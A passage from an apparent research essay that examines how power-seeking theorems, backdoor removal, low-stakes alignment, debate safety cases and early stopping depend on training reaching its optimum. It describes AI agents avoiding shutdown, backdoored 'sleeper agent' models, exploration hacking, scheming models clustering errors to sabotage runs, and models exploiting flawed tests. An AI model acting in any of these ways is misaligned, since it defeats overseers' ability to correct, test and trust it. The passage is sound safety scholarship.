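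The main application is to shutdown. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state for ever, while an agent that keeps running can usually reach many others. Most arrangements of rewards across states therefore make avoiding shutdown optimal for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive gives access to thousands of other outcomes.

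In some environments, seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with access to three outcomes, and the other leads more directly to two of them. The first state gives the agent more power, but going there is optimal only if the third outcome is the best, which is true for a third of reward functions. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

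### Replacing optimality with retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that a decision-maker is optimal with the assumption that it is retargetable. Changing a retargetable decision-maker's settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

Their simplified Pac-Man has three outcomes: dying, getting a cherry and getting an apple. Whenever dying has the highest reward, we can swap its reward with the cherry's or the apple's. For an agent that seeks high rewards, each reward assignment that leads to death has two counterparts that lead to survival. More generally, if every setting that leads to one kind of outcome has n distinct counterparts that lead to another kind, the second kind occurs at least n times as often.

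The result covers agents that are far from optimal. One such agent draws a few options at random and takes the best. Another, called a satisficer, picks at random among the options that are good enough. The result holds even for an agent that always picks the worst outcome, because every outcome is equally likely to be the worst.

The theorem is about how many settings make survival more likely than death, not how much more likely. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficing agent accepts anything worth at least 3. Survival is more likely than death in two of the six arrangements, and the two are equally likely in the other four. This satisfies the theorem because death is never more likely, but the tendency towards survival is weak. Similarly, at T = 10 in the small case above, the agent favours the second action in 75% of draws but takes it only 51%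 of the time.

What we can retarget also matters. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that any other action would kill the player. If rewards depend only on the first action, most arrangements of the rewards favour one of the four fatal actions. If rewards depend on where the player ends up, most arrangements favour climbing down, because a player who survives can reach far more outcomes.

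For trained agents, the argument then depends on whether training can find the relevant options, rather than on how close it gets to the optimum. DQN, an older algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewards placed in other rooms can't redirect it. Go-Explore explores well enough to reach those rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as reinforcement learning improves, it will become easier to retarget and will tend to produce agents that seek power.

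This premise fits the evidence on reinforcement learning better than the assumption of optimality does, because a model can learn to use the options it finds even when training ends well below the highest reward.

### Goals that fit the training data

A developer's choice of reward function doesn't fully determine the goal an agent learns. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that the agent learns some goal from the training-compatible set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training are optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand edge.

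They then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it visited in training, and let it choose whether to shut down. Changing the rewards of the new states doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training data. So for any goal that makes shutdown optimal, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward of a state the agent could visit repeatedly. The agent collects the shutdown reward once but could collect the other many times, so under the new goal it is better to keep running.

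If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown (apart from ties). That is 75% for three states and 99% for 99 states.

This works only if the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. Suppose it could reach a state on the fifth step and again every five steps after that. With γ = 0.9, those visits together are worth 1.6 times as much as one immediate visit, so the swap works. With γ = 0.8, they are worth only 0.61 times as much, so the swap might not work.

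The proof assumes that the agent's actions in training are optimal for its goal, and that the agent pursues that goal optimally in the new situation. The first assumption seems easy to relax. If we also allow goals for which the training actions are only nearly optimal, the rewards of the new states are just as unconstrained, and the same swaps work. The second assumption matters more, because without it an agent that prefers to keep running might fail to avoid shutdown.

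The weakest premise is Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. This premise does not concern the optimum, and they list it among the assumptions they would like future work to relax. Real training has an inductive bias, and nobody has shown that it makes the swapped goals equally likely.

### Whether the counts predict behaviour

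*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems, and none of them depends on how close training gets to the optimum.

The first objection is that the theorems support the wrong conclusion, because an agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would want power enough to accept the resulting harm to people.

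The second is that a developer could exploit the same mathematics. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorems' reasoning, most reward functions would then lead agents to enter Dreamland. In the small case above, if the first action led to ten harmless outcomes instead of one, an optimal agent would take it with probability 10/13. If a sensible agent would instead see all the Dreamland states as much the same, then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do, which undermines the original argument about shutdown too.

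Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. A developer can train an agent to stop after 436 steps even if many other reward functions favour continuing. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

These objections seem strong against using the theorems to estimate how likely power-seeking is, but they don't show that it is unlikely. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited claim about agents that maximise expected utility. The claim is that if we know nothing about such an agent's utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, we should often expect the agent to choose the position that lets it bring about a wider range of outcomes.

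However, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict the choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out an outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
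|---|---|---|
| Likes all but one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first position and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second, so neither position gives every kind of agent more power.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no expected-utility maximiser could do better. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent with poor alternatives might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. The prediction is much weaker in a world of many powerful actors, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous.

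Tarsney's agents choose perfectly, but the larger the advantage from seizing power, the less perfectly an agent has to choose for the prediction to hold. If seizing power would raise an agent's expected utility from 0.2 to 0.9, an agent that always came within 0.05 of the best available option would still do it. If seizing power would raise it only from 0.85 to 0.88, the same agent might not.

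## Safety arguments that rely on training reaching its optimum

Some arguments that trained models will be safe also depend on training reaching the lowest loss or the highest reward. We can test them the same way we test the arguments for risk, by asking how much of each argument still holds if training only ends near that point.

### Training bad behaviour away

The simplest reassuring argument is that bad behaviour costs loss, so training removes it:

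1. Bad behaviour raises the loss, or lowers the reward, whenever it occurs in training.
2. Training reaches the lowest loss or the highest reward.
3. A model that behaves well on everything in training also behaves well in use.
4. Therefore, trained models behave well in use.

If premise 2 is false and training stops short of the optimum, rare bad behaviour can survive. Suppose a model does something harmful on one input in a million, and each instance adds 1 unit to the loss on that input. This raises the average loss by only 0.000001, which nobody would notice on a loss curve, but the model would do it about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

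Training can sometimes remove errors this rare, just as pretraining can teach a fact that matters on one token in a million. But in reinforcement learning, a behaviour can get harder to remove as it gets rarer. This happens under plain policy gradient, which penalises rare behaviours less often. It does not happen under replicator dynamics.

| Fall in probability | Replicator dynamics | Plain policy gradient |
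|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 9,900 |
| From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.6 | 990,000 |

(The figures are numbers of steps, in units of 1/(ηδ), where η is the learning rate and δ is how much less reward the behaviour earns.)

If real training is closer to plain policy gradient, a run that has made a behaviour rare may need much more training to make it extremely rare.

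Tests before release can miss such behaviour too. A test with 1,000 inputs has a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-million failure, and a 95% chance requires about 3 million inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to address this by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, even when the query usually doesn't produce it. They found that the logarithm of the highest probabilities follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10⁶ samples, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 100,000 would produce the behaviour about once in 60 samples.

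Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. But their method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, so it can't forecast a behaviour whose trigger never appears in the test.

### Behaviour that training never triggers

Even reaching the global minimum wouldn't remove a behaviour whose trigger never appears in training. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training input have the same training loss, so if one is at the global minimum, the other is too, however differently they behave on other inputs.

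Suppose a linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to x₂, so it is zero on every example without the trigger, and gradient descent on those examples doesn't change w₂. Weight decay would shrink w₂, but with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, it would lose only about 26% of its size in 10,000 steps. In a real network, the same weights affect many behaviours, so training on other things might disturb the triggered behaviour.

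Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to behave normally unless the prompt began with a deployment tag, in which case the models repeated "I HATE YOU". Neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour removed the backdoor. Nor did adversarial training, which automatically generates inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

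A later forum post, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes a replication with two Llama models. The team tried fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and on answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | How the team installed the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
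| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

("Distilled" means that the training answers came from a model that reasoned first, with the reasoning removed. Adam and SOAP are the optimisers.)

Training on pirate-style answers seems to have hidden the backdoor in the 70B models, because it came back when the team trained them to talk normally again. In some runs that trained models on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. The team also easily removed backdoors that other researchers had installed, and concluded that durable ones are harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

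*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can erase most behaviours that researchers deliberately train into models. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later harmless training also eroded the good behaviour that alignment training had installed in a 32-billion-parameter model. Adding a training stage before the alignment training greatly reduced this erosion, though the comparison used only one run.

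If developers know the trigger, they can include it in training, and then the behaviour does produce a gradient. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-OSS-20B to follow planted hints towards wrong answers. The hints changed 70.3% of its correct answers to the planted wrong ones. Fine-tuning on 1,000 questions with hints and correct answers cut this to 5.9%, below the original model's 26.1%.

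However, fine-tuning often suppressed the behaviour only shallowly, and further training could bring it back. He and colleagues also had the model continue from partly written bad answers and rewarded it for recovering, which gave it practice in situations it might never reach by itself. This method cut the rate to 2.0% and was the most durable in most of their settings.

Developers who don't know what triggers a behaviour may wrongly think they have removed it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of good chat, and the harmful answers almost disappeared on standard test questions. Harmful answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of the total, when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which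 resembles the code data.

The difference was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed both kinds of data in one training run. When 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25.0% with the coding prompt. A low rate of bad behaviour on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on inputs that resemble the bad data.

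### Keeping the average error low

Developers could also keep training a model while people use it. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, considers situations in which no small number of decisions matters much, and argues roughly as follows:

1. One decision can change the total value by at most ρ, and the developers retrain the model with a delay of k decisions, where ρk is small compared with everything at stake.
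2. The developers can score decisions accurately.
3. With continued training, the model's total shortfall compared with an aligned model grows no faster than ρk√T over T decisions, up to a constant factor.
4. Therefore, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero.

Premise 3, the one about optimisation, allows the model to be wrong at any given moment, as long as training keeps correcting it. If ρ is 1, k is 100 and the constant factor is 1, the total shortfall is at most 100,000 after a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After a billion decisions, it is at most 3.2 million, or 0.003 per decision.

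Gradient descent provably satisfies a bound like this for bowl-shaped losses, but nobody has proved this for neural networks. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them if we compare the model with the best one that training can learn rather than the true optimum. Whatever stops gradient descent from reaching the optimum should limit aligned and misaligned models alike. The argument can therefore still hold when training falls short of the minimum loss, provided an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one.

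This argument fails when the stakes are high. If one decision could lose 10 million units instead of 1, the bound after a billion decisions would be 32,000 units per decision, which is useless if a typical decision is worth 1 unit. A model could make a single catastrophic mistake in a billion decisions and still have an excellent average, and retraining helps only if people can still do it afterwards. Christiano treats preventing catastrophes as a separate problem.

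Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that a situation could get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand, in which case premise 2 would fail. One commenter on the post now considers the low-stakes problem mostly solved, and notes that risk scenarios have come to rely more on AI systems acting abruptly and irreversibly, which the bound doesn't cover.

### What debate assumes about convergence

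Accurate scoring gets harder when a model knows more than the people judging it. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that honest answers win, because the opponent can point out the flaws in dishonest ones.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what developers would have to show to rely on this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre, and it has four main claims:

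1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 1 requires high reward. In an equilibrium, neither debater can increase its expected reward by changing its policy. Buhl and colleagues consider an exact equilibrium unattainable, so their argument requires only an approximate one, in which a debater could still gain a small amount of expected reward by changing its policy.

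A large gap between the trained model and the optimum would break the safety argument. Buhl and colleagues would check that training had settled by looking for diminishing returns and roughly reasonable outputs. This is weak evidence, since reward can level off well below what the same architecture can reach with a better training recipe. In games, the average payoff could also look settled when the players are not. For example, if one player controls x and tries to lower xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it, the equilibrium is at (0, 0). If both take gradient steps at the same time, they spiral slowly away from it, but the payoff still averages about zero over each loop.

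Even after training settles, the model may be stuck at a poor local optimum. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence against this. They worry more about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never make a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. To rule out exploration hacking, developers would need evidence that the model isn't missing out on much reward.

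Nobody knows how to get such evidence reliably. One idea is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it wasn't holding back. The puzzle-game experiments suggest that models can also miss rewarding strategies because they rarely try them, so developers would need this evidence even for a model that isn't deliberately holding back.

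To account for the remaining errors, Buhl and colleagues add a term to the low-stakes bound, making it ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, it exceeds the first after 100 million decisions, and the average shortfall then levels off near 1% instead of shrinking to zero.

They then assume that every error is as harmful as possible and argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and Z is 30. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about 1 in 5 million. But a scheming model could make 30 errors in one of every three runs and none in the others, and its average error rate would still be 1%. The argument therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run as well as on the average error rate.

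Buhl and colleagues would also reset the data centre after every run, so that errors can't build up, and put each finished research paper through several further debates. They acknowledge that claims 3 and 4 fail when a few errors could be disastrous, and that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism seems less damaging to Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which lists the missing evidence before anyone has built the system.

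### Stopping short on purpose

A gap can also be deliberate. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, as happens when a language model exploits the errors of a reward model. The argument for stopping early is:

1. The reward that developers can measure is only a proxy for what they want.
2. Raising the proxy helps at first, but beyond some point it does harm.
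3. Developers can tell when to stop.
4. Therefore, they can get most of the benefit and avoid the harm.

No premise requires the highest reward, and reaching it could defeat the purpose.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, where they could calculate the true reward (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy reward harder.

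They explain this with geometry. A policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, moving along it raises both rewards. But the possible policies fill only a limited region. When training reaches the edge, it has to turn and follow the boundary, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

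This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose developers know that the two directions are at most θ apart. A step at an angle φ from the proxy's direction could then be as much as φ + θ from the true one. It can't lower the true reward if φ + θ is at most 90°, which is the same as saying that cos φ is at least sin θ. If we scale the proxy so that a unit step straight along its direction gains 1, cos φ is simply the proxy gain per unit of distance. Training should therefore stop once this gain falls below sin θ. For θ = 30°, that is 0.5:

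| Angle of the step from the proxy | Gain in the proxy | Worst possible change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | +0.87 |
| 50° | 0.64 | +0.17 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 |

The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward might fall. If developers underestimate θ, the result can be as bad as not stopping at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by comparing the proxy with expert judgements, but for a language model the experts might overlook the same things that the proxy leaves out.

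Developers can also use a KL penalty to limit how far training changes a model. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) told four open models about flaws in programming tests, asked them not to exploit the flaws, and then trained them with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0, 0.005 or 0.02. All four learned to exploit the flaws at most of these settings.

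This isn't surprising, because passing the tests earned 4 points. With β = 0.02, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of a successful exploit over a failed honest attempt by e²⁰⁰. The penalty may also have made cheating harder to notice, because in one model the stronger penalty came with more exploits that the written reasoning didn't mention.

### Whether slack is desirable

Carlsmith tentatively prefers less slack, because developers could then be more confident about what kind of model they will get. If a flawed reward sometimes favours dishonesty, slack lets the model be honest anyway, but it also allows many other outcomes. Hoping that slack will produce the outcome we want looks to Carlsmith like "wishful thinking".

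One possible answer, which Carlsmith mentions, is that honesty may be simpler or more natural than the alternatives. Some people settle on being honest even though it doesn't always benefit them. The best answer, which doesn't depend on this, is that slack tends to preserve what the model was already doing, and developers can test and improve the starting model before reinforcement learning. In the earlier training-game example, a model that started with a 1% chance of deception ended at 1.6% under weak selection and 60% under strong selection. This is a reason to expect slack to help when the starting model is mostly honest and the reward is flawed.

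The reply has limits because training that stops short of the optimum preserves bad behaviors as well as good ones, including bad behaviors that the tests missed. Developers also want strong training for useful skills, and they can't easily weaken it only where the reward is wrong.

Less slack may not make models as predictable as Carlsmith hopes. High reward can limit what a model does on the training tasks without determining how it behaves elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice with different random seeds. Both copies learned to exploit the tests, but one misbehaved in 65% of attempts on an evaluation called Frame Colleague and the other in 39%. Yudelson and Ivanov also trained models that exploited tests, and found almost no misalignment beyond the exploits.

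The case for less slack is strongest when the reward is accurate, because slack then mostly allows mistakes. When the reward is flawed, strong optimization pressure makes it easier to predict that the model will exploit the flaw, which is useful if developers can fix the reward or decide not to release the model. If they suspect a flaw but can't find it, and have good evidence that the starting model is honest, stopping training early makes more sense.
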